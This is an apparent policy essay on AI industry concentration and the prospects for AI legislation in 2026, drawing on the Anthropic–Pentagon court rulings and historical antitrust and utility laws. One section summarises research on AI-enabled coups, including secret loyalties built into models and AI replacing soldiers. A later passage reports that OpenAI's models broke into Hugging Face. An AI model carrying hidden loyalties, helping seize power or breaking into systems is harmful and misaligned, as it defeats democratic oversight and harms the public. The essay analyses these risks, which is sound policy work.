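The first law requires the Secretary to consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. Judge Rita Lin found that the whole justification was a four-page memo written after the public announcements. Nothing in the record addressed less intrusive measures, and the government conceded procedural errors. The day after the formal designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a contract. Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech and denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. She stressed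 that the Pentagon could choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit took the government's fear of failure in battle more seriously. Claude had refused some requests from government users, and Anthropic and the government had disagreed about whether the contract allowed its use in an overseas operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. In the court's view, the Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a weapon would fail to engage. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds in safety limits.

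The rulings conflict less than their results suggest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute that the other statute requires a bad motive or that Anthropic had none. The court also resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The rulings do conflict over the government's motive, and Lin's reading fits the events better, since the punishment came a day after Amodei's public refusal and went far beyond ending a contract.

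The majority had a fair point that an army must know its systems will work, but its reasoning could apply well beyond this case. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether a cloud provider that threatens to cut off a government customer over unpaid bills would now be a supply-chain risk. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that the "decision came first, with rationales supplied after the fact", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

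Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on 13 October. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business.

### How a small group could seize power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought set out the danger most fully in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They identify three ways AI could let someone stage a coup without many people's cooperation. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build secret loyalties into a model, and every agency that used the model would inherit them. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that far surpasses everyone else's at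 strategy, hacking or weapons design. In each case, the plotter could be a head of state or a lab executive.

*AI Behind Closed Doors (2025)* describes an executive who, with a few trusted researchers, gets unrestricted access to a company's next model before anyone outside knows about it. *Gradual Disempowerment (2025)* explains what a state would gain from automating its police and soldiers. Human police and soldiers can refuse orders, overthrow a government that antagonises them, or stand by while others do. Automation would weaken these restraints, and AI surveillance could stop protests before they grew. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion (2025)* describes a slower route, in which a company or country turns a temporary lead into permanent dominance, for example by filing patents on a huge scale or shaping regulation in its favour.

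These arguments depend on AI becoming able to do the work of soldiers and officials reliably, and on one group having far better systems than its opponents. Leads are currently short, and armies still consist of people. But the two uses that Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, would matter most to an autocrat. Hegseth answered that "unelected tech executives" should not decide how the country fights. Nobody elected Amodei, but a government that can use AI for anything lawful, under laws written before such AI existed, also escapes much democratic control.

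Davidson and his co-authors propose safeguards for both companies and governments:

- Developers should train models to refuse to help with a coup, and outsiders should test them for hidden loyalties.
- Several teams or institutions should have access to the strongest systems, so that no one person controls them alone.
- Governments should buy AI from more than one supplier and set legal rules for its use by officials and the armed forces.

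### Does concentrated industry help dictators?

In *Fascism and Monopoly* (2020), Daniel Crane, a law professor at the University of Michigan, concluded that the extreme concentration of German industry helped Hitler consolidate power and prepare for war. A dictator who faces a few giant firms needs to win over only a few executives. For example, the chemical company IG Farben was the largest donor after Hitler met with industrialists in February 1933, and by December the government had guaranteed the price of its synthetic petrol.

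The historian Henry Turner showed in 1985 that big business gave the Nazis relatively little before they took office, so industrial concentration is a poor explanation for Hitler's rise to power. The Nazis also increased concentration themselves, through a July 1933 law that let the government force firms into cartels. Germany's case alone also proves little, since Sweden remained a democracy even though the Wallenberg family controlled much of its industry.

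The effect of having many AI labs depends on what a would-be autocrat needs. Suppose each lab independently has an 80% chance of refusing to build a system for spying on citizens. With one lab, the government has a 20% chance of getting its system. With five, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns.

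An autocrat who wants to deny strong AI to everyone else must control all the labs. If each lab independently has a 50% chance of giving in to pressure, his chance of controlling them all is 50% with one lab and about 3% with five. Breaking up labs would therefore protect against a monopoly on powerful AI, but not against its abuse by a government that already has one willing supplier. Preventing that abuse calls for limits on the government.

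### Safeguards that bind both sides

Earlier statutes varied widely in how far they restrained the officials who enforced them:

| Statute | Who decided | Court review | Expiry | Role for states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Industrial Recovery Act, 1933 | The president, on codes that industries wrote | Yes, and the Supreme Court struck it down | After two years | Minor |
| Public Utility Holding Company Act, 1935 | Independent commission | Yes | None | States still regulated local utilities |
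| Atomic Energy Act, 1946 | Independent commission | Little, since the government owned the industry | None | None |
| Atomic Energy Act, 1954 | The same commission | Yes | Reactor licences lasted up to 40 years | From 1959, for some nuclear materials |
| Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Commerce Department | Mostly exempt from the usual review | None | None |

**Independent commissions** have members with fixed terms, whom a president can dismiss only for cause. The SEC broke up the utility pyramids under three presidents, despite lobbying of both parties, which a cabinet department might not have managed. But in March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic members despite such a rule, so Congress can no longer count on that protection. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that his administration has considered a regulator modelled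 on FINRA, the private body through which American brokers police themselves. Such a body would be harder for a president to command but easier for the labs that paid for it to influence.

**Judicial review** worked quickly for Anthropic in California, where Judge Lin suspended the government's measures within four weeks. The appeals court in Washington refused to do so, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The appeals court took more than six months to decide the case, longer than most leads in AI last. Congress could make emergency orders lapse after two weeks unless a judge confirmed them, hearing any secret evidence in closed session. The government would then have to prove its case early, so the company would not have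 to spend months disproving it.

**Published reasons** let outsiders check both the regulator and the firm. In 1934 the government discovered that it had been prosecuting oil producers under a rule that had accidentally dropped out of the official text. The next year, Congress created the Federal Register to publish federal rules. In July 2026 the White House sent draft safety standards for frontier models to the labs, but the public had seen no draft by the end of the month. Some secrecy is necessary, because a detailed account of a jailbreak would help people use it. The senators sensibly asked for an unclassified answer with a classified annex.

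**Sunset clauses** make a power or an order expire unless someone renews it. They suit individual orders better than whole regulators, since a lab could outwait a regulator that was about to close. Suspensions under the FRONTIER Act would lapse this way, but the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic had no end date.

**States** can act when a president will not, and the president cannot dismiss their attorneys general. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June, would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years. Companies reasonably want one set of rules instead of fifty. Congress could write a federal standard and let state attorneys general enforce it in court, which would keep the rules uniform and give the president less control over enforcement.

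None of these safeguards covers the government as a customer. A June presidential memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with suppliers that repeatedly limit lawful government uses of their tools. The House's annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to keep human commanders responsible when AI helps to use force, and would protect whistleblowers who report AI incidents there. Soldiers who refused an unlawful order could then still be heard, but AI that carried out such an order would need a separate rule.

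## Political conditions under which legislatures have acted

Legislatures have seldom voted to break up or divide powerful companies. To learn when they do, researchers need to compare the laws that passed with the attempts that failed. Even if every successful law followed a scandal, scandals could be poor predictors, because many others may have led to no law.

Accounts of the successes keep returning to six conditions:

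- a crisis or scandal that turns ordinary voters against the companies
- an official inquiry that does most of its work before the legislature votes
- a large majority for the measure, with the president or prime minister pushing for it
- organised businesses that would gain from restraining the incumbents
- a workable legal plan, meaning one that some public body could carry out and the courts would uphold
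- outside force, such as an occupying army

### The fight over the utility pyramids

In 1928, before the crisis in America's utilities, the Senate ordered the FTC to investigate the industry. The utilities had lobbied against an inquiry by a Senate committee because they expected the FTC to be gentler. By 1935 the FTC had published 84 volumes of hearings and testimony, according to the SEC Historical Society's *Achieving Success Through Delay*.

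The crisis came in the middle of this work. Samuel Insull, who chaired the boards of companies that controlled utilities in 32 states, lost his empire in 1932 and fled abroad to avoid arrest. After the crash of 1929, holding companies with $1.7 billion of outstanding securities went bankrupt, and 23 more companies stopped paying interest. Many of those who lost money were middle-class savers who had thought utility shares and bonds were safe.

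Franklin Roosevelt had fought the power companies as governor of New York. In his 1932 presidential campaign he blamed high electricity prices on weak state regulation, according to Reavis's *The History of Economic Thought Surrounding the Public Utility Holding Company Act*. The elections of November 1934 gave his party 69 of 96 Senate seats and 322 of 435 House seats. In January 1935 he asked Congress to abolish "the evil of holding companies".

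Roosevelt had several plans to choose from. Some members of Congress wanted to nationalise the utilities, and some advisers wanted to tax dividends between companies until the pyramids collapsed. Wendell Willkie, who ran the holding company Commonwealth & Southern, told Roosevelt that the industry could get rid of holding companies if Congress passed a federal incorporation law, similar to a national charter. According to a HistoryNet article adapted from John A. Riggs's book *High Tension*, Roosevelt had some sympathy for this idea, but Willkie was so rude that the meeting became a quarrel. Roosevelt chose regulation by the SEC, with the "death sentence" for scattered groups. Benjamin Cohen and Thomas Corcoran, who had drafted earlier securities legislation, wrote the bill.

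Joseph Kennedy, the SEC's first chairman, warned Roosevelt that the bill's "death sentence" clause would expose the commission to pressure it might not withstand, according to the SEC Historical Society's *PUHCA*. The companies urged their shareholders to write to Congress. Willkie seemed reasonable because he attacked only that clause and accepted the rest of the bill.

In the Senate, an amendment to remove the death sentence failed by one vote after the bill's sponsor read out a note from Roosevelt opposing it. Twenty-eight Democrats voted for the amendment. On 1 July the House rejected the death sentence by 246 votes to 146. The procedure kept no record of how each member voted, so Roosevelt could not reward his supporters or punish the rest. The next day the House passed a weaker bill.

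Senator Hugo Black of Alabama opened hearings on the utilities' lobbying on 12 July. Representative Dennis Driscoll testified that he had received more than 800 telegrams against the bill from one small town in Pennsylvania. Nearly three-quarters of the senders had names from the early part of the alphabet, as if someone had worked through a telephone book, and many denied sending anything. A salesman for Associated Gas & Electric, a ten-layer corporate pyramid, had organised the telegrams, and the company had paid messenger boys three cents for each signature. Black's committee traced more than 14,000 telegrams to only eleven places, according to Ritchie's *Public Utilities Holding Company Act*.

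The company's founder, Howard Hopson, dodged the committee's investigators for weeks, until the Senate issued a warrant for his arrest. Black then used evidence including Hopson's tax return to show that the company had diverted other shareholders' dividends to him.

The telegrams probably affected the outcome less than their fame suggests. The House rejected the death sentence again on 1 August, almost three weeks after the hearings began, and negotiators from the two chambers were still deadlocked in mid-August. Roosevelt then asked the chairman of the House tax committee to hold back a popular tax bill so that Congress could not go home. He also offered a compromise that let groups keep some additional systems and up to two tiers. The House accepted the compromise by 219 to 142, and Roosevelt signed the Act on 26 August.

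Black's revelations helped keep the Senate's negotiators firm. The president's pressure and his concession seem to have influenced the House more than the revelations did. The one-vote margin in the Senate also shows that the Act could easily have been much milder, even with a huge Democratic majority.

### Railways and trusts

Lobbying had backfired on large companies before. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt wanted a Bureau of Corporations to investigate big business, but many in Congress opposed it. He overcame them by publishing a telegram in which Standard Oil executives lobbied against the bureau, according to *The Problem of Bigness* (Lamoreaux, 2019), a history of American policy towards large firms.

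The bureau later reported that Standard Oil was still getting what amounted to secret discounts from railways. That report spurred Congress to pass the Hepburn Act of 1906, which the Senate approved by 71 votes to 3. The Act mainly concerned railway rates. Independent mines had campaigned for the clause that separated railways from coal mining, which was a small part of a popular bill.

Official inquiries do not always help reformers. In 1905 the same bureau reported that the big meatpackers' prices and profits were reasonable, without examining the strongest evidence of collusion. The report caused outrage. A court also ruled that prosecutors could not use the data the bureau had collected from the meatpackers, so the government's case against them failed.

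The main antitrust laws had broad support too. More than a dozen states had passed their own before Congress enacted the Sherman Act in 1890. In 1911 the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil but implied that some restraints of trade could be reasonable. The ruling alarmed people who already thought the law was too weak. In 1914 Congress responded by voting, mostly by large margins, to ban specific practices and create the FTC.

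### Banks, with a crisis and without one

Congress separated banks from securities firms in 1933 partly because the public wanted something else in the same bill. A Senate inquiry led by the lawyer Ferdinand Pecora had put the investment banks' misconduct on the front pages, but voters cared more about getting insurance for their deposits. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* (2021), a study of seven American financial laws, describes the Act as a bargain between people with different aims:

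- Senator Carter Glass wanted the separation and had long opposed deposit insurance.
- Representative Henry Steagall wanted deposit insurance, largely to protect small local banks from competitors with many branches.
- Roosevelt disliked deposit insurance but gave way after his temporary closure of the banks, which had in effect guaranteed all deposits and quickly restored confidence.

Some bankers supported the separation of commercial and investment banking. Winthrop Aldrich, who had recently taken charge of Chase National Bank, endorsed it publicly in March 1933. The crisis mattered, but Democrats had also called for deposit insurance after the panic of 1907, without success.

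Congress passed the 1956 law separating banks from ordinary commerce without a crisis to prompt it. The law's main target was Transamerica, which owned insurance and mortgage companies as well as banks in several western states. In 1942 federal regulators ordered Transamerica to stop buying banks, and its founder, A.P. Giannini, ignored them. The Federal Reserve then brought an antitrust case and lost.

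Senator Paul Douglas, a liberal Democrat, pushed for the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 with support from banking trade associations, which complained that holding companies had unfair advantages over independent banks. Bills on the subject had been before Congress for about twenty years. Senate Democrats voted 40–5 for the Act and Republicans 24–15. President Eisenhower signed it but complained that its exemptions kept it from achieving its aims. The Federal Reserve had helped start the campaign but largely opposed the final version.

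### Japan and Israel

When the occupation of Japan began in 1945, American policy already called for dissolving the zaibatsu conglomerates, and the occupation authorities could make the Japanese parliament pass the laws they wanted. The largest groups offered to dissolve their own holding companies that November, probably hoping for milder terms. In 1946 a mission of American antitrust experts, led by the economist Corwin Edwards, recommended going further, and in December 1947 the parliament passed a law against excessive concentrations of economic power.

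Japanese opponents could not stop this programme, but the authorities cut it back under pressure from the United States, where critics called it socialist and the government increasingly wanted Japan's economy to recover. The authorities had listed 325 companies for possible break-up under the 1947 law and eventually split 11.

In Israel, as in the American utility case, the inquiry came before the public anger. In October 2010, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's government appointed a committee of senior officials to study economic concentration. The next summer, consumers boycotted cottage cheese over its price, and people protesting housing costs pitched tents on a Tel Aviv boulevard. Around 400,000 people, about one Israeli in twenty, demonstrated on 3 September 2011.

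The committee published its draft proposals the following month and its final ones in 2012. In response to the protests, the government set up a separate committee under the economist Manuel Trajtenberg, which dealt mainly with taxes, housing and the cost of living. The Israeli parliament passed the concentration law in December 2013 by 72 votes to none. The protests probably made the plan very hard to vote against, although they did not produce it.

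### Attempts that failed

In September 1971 Senator Fred Harris introduced a bill to break up the leading firms in concentrated industries. George McGovern co-sponsored it and made monopoly a theme of his presidential campaign. Nader noted this with approval in *McGovern on Monopoly*. In March 1972 Harris told the Senate that people wanted action on corporate power (*Monopoly and Corporate Power*, 1972). McGovern lost 49 of the 50 states in the presidential election that November.

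Senator Philip Hart's Industrial Reorganization Act went furthest. It would have presumed that firms had monopoly power in any of three situations:

- Four or fewer companies made half the sales in a market.
- A company earned more than 15% a year on its net worth, after tax, for five years in a row.
- Large competitors had not seriously competed on price for three years.

The Industrial Reorganization Act would have created a commission to draw up plans for reorganising seven industries, including cars, steel, energy and computers. Senator Hart's subcommittee began hearings on the bill in March 1973 and was still holding them a year later (Senate Judiciary Committee, *The Industrial Reorganization Act*, 1974). Reason's *Sense and Nonsense About Monopoly* objected that the bill would "define bigness as badness". Neither President Nixon nor President Ford supported it, and it never came to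 a vote on the Senate floor.

A proposal to break up one unpopular industry, the major oil companies, came closer to passing. The Senate rejected it by 54 votes to 45 in October 1975, two years after the Arab oil embargo. By the late 1970s the political opportunity had passed. Inflation was high, American manufacturing was in trouble, and, as Lamoreaux puts it, this did not seem a good time to attack the country's largest employers.

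In May 2010 the Senate rejected an amendment by Sherrod Brown and Ted Kaufman to the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American law passed in response to the 2008 financial crisis. The amendment would have barred any bank from holding more than 10% of the country's insured deposits or having other debts above 2% of national output, according to American Banker's *Senate Rejects Measure to Cap Size of Banks*. The limit on other debts would have been about $300 billion.

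The amendment lost 61 to 33. Thirty Democrats and three Republicans voted for it, but Christopher Dodd, the chairman of the Banking Committee, voted against it, according to HuffPost (2010). The Obama administration also opposed it. Small banks disliked the largest banks' advantages, but put much of their effort into winning exemptions from the wider bill. The Senate passed that bill two weeks later, 59 to 39. Kaufman voted for it although he thought it did too little about the biggest banks, according to the University of Delaware Library's *Dodd-Frank*. The commission that Congress had set up to investigate the crisis did not report until January 2011.

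The House Judiciary Committee investigated Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon for 16 months and published its report in October 2020. In June 2021 Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, which would have let the government sue to force large platforms to give up businesses that created a conflict of interest. Amazon might have had to sell its cloud division and its delivery network, according to Platformer's *The Big Tech antitrust bills get their hearing*.

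A House committee approved the Ending Platform Monopolies Act by 21 votes to 20, with four Democrats against it, according to Politico's *House panel approves plan to help break up tech giants*. Moderates worried about the effect on the economy, and some of the doubters came from California, where three of the four companies targeted by the bill have their headquarters. The bill had seven Republican sponsors, but the Democrats' House majority was so narrow that, without Republican votes, five Democratic defections on the floor would have defeated it. LegiScan's *Ending Platform Monopolies Act* (2021) records no further action after the bill left the committee. A milder Senate bill, which would have stopped platforms from favouring their own products, cleared its committee by 16 votes to 6 in January 2022 but never reached the floor either.

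After each failure, Congress passed something weaker. In 1976 it passed the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act, which required companies to notify the government before large mergers. In 2010 it regulated large banks more strictly but did not break them up. At the end of 2022 it raised the filing fees for large mergers and made it harder for companies to move states' antitrust suits to courts they preferred.

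### Successes and failures compared

| Case | Crisis or scandal | Earlier inquiry | Large majority and executive backing | Business opponents | Workable plan | Outside force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Passed** | | | | | | |
| Hepburn Act, 1906 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Glass-Steagall, 1933 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Utility Act, 1935 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
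| Bank Holding Company Act, 1956 | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | No |
| Japan, 1945–47 | Yes | Partly | Not needed | No | Yes | Yes |
| Israel, 2013 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| **Failed** | | | | | | |
| Harris and Hart bills, 1971–76 | Partly | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Cap on bank size, 2010 | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| Ending Platform Monopolies Act, 2021 | Partly | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |

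Some of these entries are judgement calls. In 1935, for instance, the utilities' organised opponents were mostly towns and politicians who wanted public power, not rival companies. In the 1970s the country had an oil crisis and the Watergate scandal, but neither was about industrial concentration in general.

A workable plan is the only condition that every success fully met, but the failed cap on bank size had one too. Whether a plan counts as workable also depends on hindsight. If the Supreme Court had struck down the 1935 utility law before its hostile justices left, the law's plan would now count as unworkable.

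An inquiry had at least begun in every case, including the failures, which suggests that inquiries help reformers but are rarely enough. Five of the six successes followed a crisis or scandal, but the 2008 financial crisis, the worst since the 1930s, did not lead to a cap on bank size. Rival businesses helped reformers in 1906 and 1956, though Israel and Japan acted without such help.

A large majority with executive backing best separates the successes from the failures, since no failed bill had it. That is close to a truism, because bills pass when enough members vote for them. The evidence on party majorities is more useful. A party majority helps much less on this subject than on most others, because the companies have supporters in both parties. In 2010 Democrats held 59 Senate seats, counting two independents who sat with them, but about half of them opposed the cap. In 1935 they held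 72% of the seats and their president campaigned hard for the bill, yet the death-sentence clause survived by only one vote.

Nine cases cannot settle which conditions caused the successes. Six conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 2^6 = 64 ways, so at least 55 combinations have no example. Some conditions could also match the successes by coincidence. If six conditions had no effect but each was independently present in 80% of cases, any given one would have a 0.8^6, or about 26%, chance of being present in all six successes. The chance that at least one of them would be present in all six is 1 − (1 − 0.26)^6, or about 84%. A researcher who looked only at the successes would therefore probably find a condition that seemed necessary but had no effect.

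The conditions also influence each other. A scandal can lead to an inquiry or make a president take up the subject, and an inquiry can uncover a scandal. The table includes only failures that got far enough to leave a record. Many proposals probably never became bills because their supporters could see they had no chance.

Legal scholars disagree about how much crises matter. Roberta Romano's "iron law" holds that major financial laws are always driven by crises and so tend to be hasty and poorly designed. *The Contingent Origins of Financial Legislation* argues that almost anything can be the trigger, including an election, a scandal or a merger, and that the coalitions behind such laws are temporary. The 1956 Act is a strong counterexample to the iron law. But all seven of the study's main cases became law, so the study can show that laws have passed without a crisis but is weaker evidence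 of how much a crisis improves the odds of passage.

### Fear of bigness, rival firms and loyal customers

Lamoreaux argues that Americans have always feared the political power of big companies as well as high prices. Standard Oil's share of the petroleum industry rose from about 4% to 90% during the 1870s, while the price of refined oil fell from about 25 cents a gallon to less than 10. Public anger at the company came from its treatment of competitors and its influence on politics, such as the $250,000 it gave to help defeat William Jennings Bryan in the 1896 presidential election. This suggests that a campaign against concentrated control can succeed without rising prices.

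The new laws may also have calmed the public. Lamoreaux cites a study of newspapers in which the share of mentions of "monopoly" that were unfavourable fell from about 75% in the late 19th century to a little over 50% from the 1920s, though large firms were as entrenched as ever by then. Passing a mild law may therefore make a stronger one less likely, although we cannot tell from the newspapers whether the laws caused the change.

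Law professor Mark Roe (1990), in *Political and Legal Restraints on Ownership and Control of Public Companies*, gives several reasons why the United States kept its banks and other financial institutions small and separate: a belief that dispersed finance would be more stable, the states' separate banking systems, rivalry between types of institution, and popular mistrust of powerful ones. According to a review published by the Independent Institute, he gives less weight to interest groups alone because few of them clearly gained from fragmentation. The 1956 Act fits this account fairly well. Trade associations had an interest in restraining Transamerica, but they needed allies in Congress who feared concentrated power for its own sake.

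Political scientists Pepper Culpepper and Kathleen Thelen think that today's large platforms have a defence the old monopolies lacked, which they call "platform power" in *Are We All Amazon Primed?* (2019). People depended on their electricity company but did not love it, so politicians could win votes by attacking it. Many people do like Google or Amazon, which makes politicians reluctant to pass a law that might take away something voters use every day. In a 2018 Pew Research Center survey, 56% of Americans thought technology companies should restrict false information online even at some cost to freedom of information, and only 39% thought the government should.

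In 1935, Associated Gas & Electric had to pay for signatures on telegrams to Congress because few customers would defend it, whereas a popular platform can ask millions of real users to write.

Culpepper and Thelen expect the alliance between a company and its users to break when an issue sets their interests against each other, or when it makes people think as citizens instead of consumers. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that American intelligence agencies had been collecting data from the large internet companies. Public interest in a European data protection law jumped, and the final version was considerably stronger. After the 2018 scandal over the use of Facebook data by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, California passed a broad privacy law within a week of its drafting.

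Their article is mainly an attempt to define a new kind of power, and its examples illustrate the theory without testing it. Both examples concern privacy, and privacy laws don't break up companies. A better test came in March 2024, when TikTok urged its American users to call Congress about a bill that would ban the app unless its Chinese owner sold it. Thousands called, and the committee considering the bill approved it that day by 50 votes to none. It became law the next month. Members saw TikTok as a threat to national security, which fits the theory's point about citizens. But the law concerned foreign ownership, not the company's size.

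### How long the laws lasted

| Law | Later changes | Years until repeal |
|---|---|---|
| Railway commodities clause, 1906 | The Supreme Court narrowed it in 1909, and Congress dropped it in 1995 | 89 |
| Glass-Steagall, 1933 | The Federal Reserve loosened it from 1987, and Congress repealed part of it in 1999 | 66 |
| Utility Holding Company Act, 1935 | Congress exempted wholesale power producers in 1992 and repealed the Act in 2005 | 70 |
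| Japan's ban on holding companies, 1947 | The Japanese parliament lifted it in 1997 | 50 |
| Bank Holding Company Act, 1956 | Congress extended it in 1970 and loosened it in 1994 and 1999 | Still in force |
| Israel's concentration law, 2013 | None of comparable size | Still in force |

Four of the six laws are now wholly or partly out of force, but they lasted between 50 and 89 years. As happened with the railways, a law can lose much of its effect long before anyone repeals it.

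Companies disadvantaged by Glass-Steagall kept trying to change it, and from 1979 to 1998 Congress seriously considered repealing or rewriting it, or the Bank Holding Company Act, about once every two years. Each attempt failed because banks, securities firms and insurers all feared that a change would favour one of the others. Glass-Steagall lasted partly because it had given each industry a protected market.

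The 1998 merger of Citicorp and Travelers ended this stalemate. A week before the announcement, *Business Week* had asked whether Congress might repeal the separation that year and answered, "Fat chance". Federal law gave the merged company, Citigroup, two years to sell the businesses it could not legally keep, or up to five with the Federal Reserve's permission. If Congress did nothing, Citigroup would have to give up businesses that brought in about half of Travelers' revenue.

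Citicorp, which had opposed several earlier bills, now led the lobbying, and the trade associations of all three industries accepted provisions they disliked. When negotiations stalled in 1999, Senator Phil Gramm told Citigroup's lobbyist to have co-chief executive Sandy Weill call the White House. Weill called President Clinton that night, and within hours the negotiators had agreed on several compromises. Congress repealed the restrictions weeks later by large bipartisan majorities.

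The utility law had no such moment, and its repeal came more than twenty years after the SEC had asked for it.

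## The politics of AI legislation at the end of 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control on 3 January 2027. The United States now has some of the conditions that preceded earlier laws against concentrated private power, including a crisis and a new majority that promises inquiries. But the president opposes mandatory rules for AI, and much of the public anger concerns safety, electricity bills and China. Congress could respond to all three without changing who owns the AI companies.

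### The break-ins, the fall in shares and the Nvidia affair

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, members of both parties proposed laws on shutdown switches and on tracking AI agents, according to *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026). In November, outages disrupted email, air travel and banking. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said investigators had found no cyberattack, but the outages still made people more worried about AI.

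Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, two days after the election. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) attributes the fall to investors' fears that the new Congress would slow AI and their doubts that the industry's spending would pay off. The political effect may differ from that of the utility crash, when savers who lost money in 1932 as holding companies failed blamed the promoters. AI companies can blame Congress, because the expectation of regulation caused part of investors' losses.

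The Nvidia scandal began on 29 October, when the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials considered a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, to be a Chinese intelligence asset. She had a close relationship with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer, already faced allegations of helping restricted chips reach China. Huang acknowledged an affair on 8 November and resigned on the 12th, and Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the board reinstated him by the 23rd, after President Trump lobbied it directly.

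The reinstatement angered some Republicans as well as Democrats. But both parties mainly want tighter export controls, and their leaders in the House support adding chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. These would limit where Nvidia can sell but would not affect its position in the US market. As with TikTok in 2024, Congress seems more willing to act on a company's links to China than on its size.

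### The new majority and the veto

Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats (about 60%) and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. They held 74% of the House and 72% of the Senate when Congress passed the utility law in 1935.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | About 30 |
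| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

The biggest change is in the House, where Democrats could lose only four votes and still pass a bill in 2021, but could lose 41 in 2027. Passing a bill remains difficult in the Senate. If Democratic senators split over breaking up AI companies as they did in the 2010 vote on capping bank size, about 28 of the 56 would vote in favour.

Trump has promised to veto Democratic bills freely, telling Fox News that he would return them "with a nice stamp, veto" (Lotz (2026), in *The new battle for Congress*). He has since softened this a little, signalling in late November that he could work with Democrats while repeating the threat (Reed (2026), in *Trump dubs himself ‘Veto Corleone’ as Democrats prepare to take power*). Senator Bernie Sanders thinks Trump may be persuadable on AI safety because "he changes his mind every day" (McQue (2026), in *Regulating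 AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*).

Congress overrode Trump's veto of the defence bill in 2021, with votes from both parties. Attaching AI rules to a must-pass bill is therefore probably the best way to get them past a Trump veto. This approach suits short provisions that already have Republican support. A clause dividing Google would give many members a reason to vote against the whole defence bill.

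The election gave Democrats a weaker mandate on AI than some of them claim. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 23% of voters in NBC's exit poll called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But CBS News (2026) found that the vote was mainly a judgement on Trump and the economy, and just over half of voters had an unfavourable view of the Democratic Party.

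### What the new committee chairs want to investigate

The FTC had been investigating the industry for seven years when Congress passed the utility law. The planned AI inquiries have much less earlier investigation to build on. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) quotes lawmakers' promises, and most entries from late November concern Nvidia, its chip exports and Trump's part in Huang's return. Representative Greg Casar wants AI executives to testify under oath. In October, House Democrats asked five AI companies to describe their security practices and report cases in which models had acted against their designers' intentions.

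The closest thing to an inquiry into market power is a letter of 30 November from Casar, Representative Pramila Jayapal and 35 other House Democrats. They accuse Google of planning to cut off schools' access to its search engine if they disable AI for students, and ask the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate. Twenty-five incoming members endorsed a companion letter to Google. Even if all 62 serve next year, they will be about a quarter of House Democrats, and asking for an investigation commits them to far less than voting for a break-up.

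Jayapal also held a hearing on AI in September, according to News India Times, with witnesses including a former Meta employee and the co-director of the AI Now Institute. But she held it as co-chair of the Monopoly Busters Caucus, and a caucus cannot issue subpoenas. The Senate could order the FTC to study the whole industry, as it did with utilities in 1928. The current FTC would be reluctant to investigate, since its chairman already sees strong competition among AI developers.

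### Neighbours, rivals, workers and money

People who live near data centres are the best-organised opponents of the AI industry. On election day, voters approved 40 of 41 local and state measures to limit data centres or related building, including a ban on their construction in Ohio, according to The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed data centres in their communities. Asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills, while 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and the industry. Someone who objects to the noise would object just as much to a data centre owned by an independent cloud company.

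Rival businesses have more reason to want structural change. The Little Tech Association, founded in 2026, has about 200 member companies, including Yelp and the coding company Replit. But one of its first acts was to send a letter urging the government not to ban Chinese open-source models, so it may disagree with the safety movement over licensing. Smaller cloud companies could gain if the law separated cloud computing from model development, though CoreWeave rents to OpenAI and has little reason to campaign against the leading labs.

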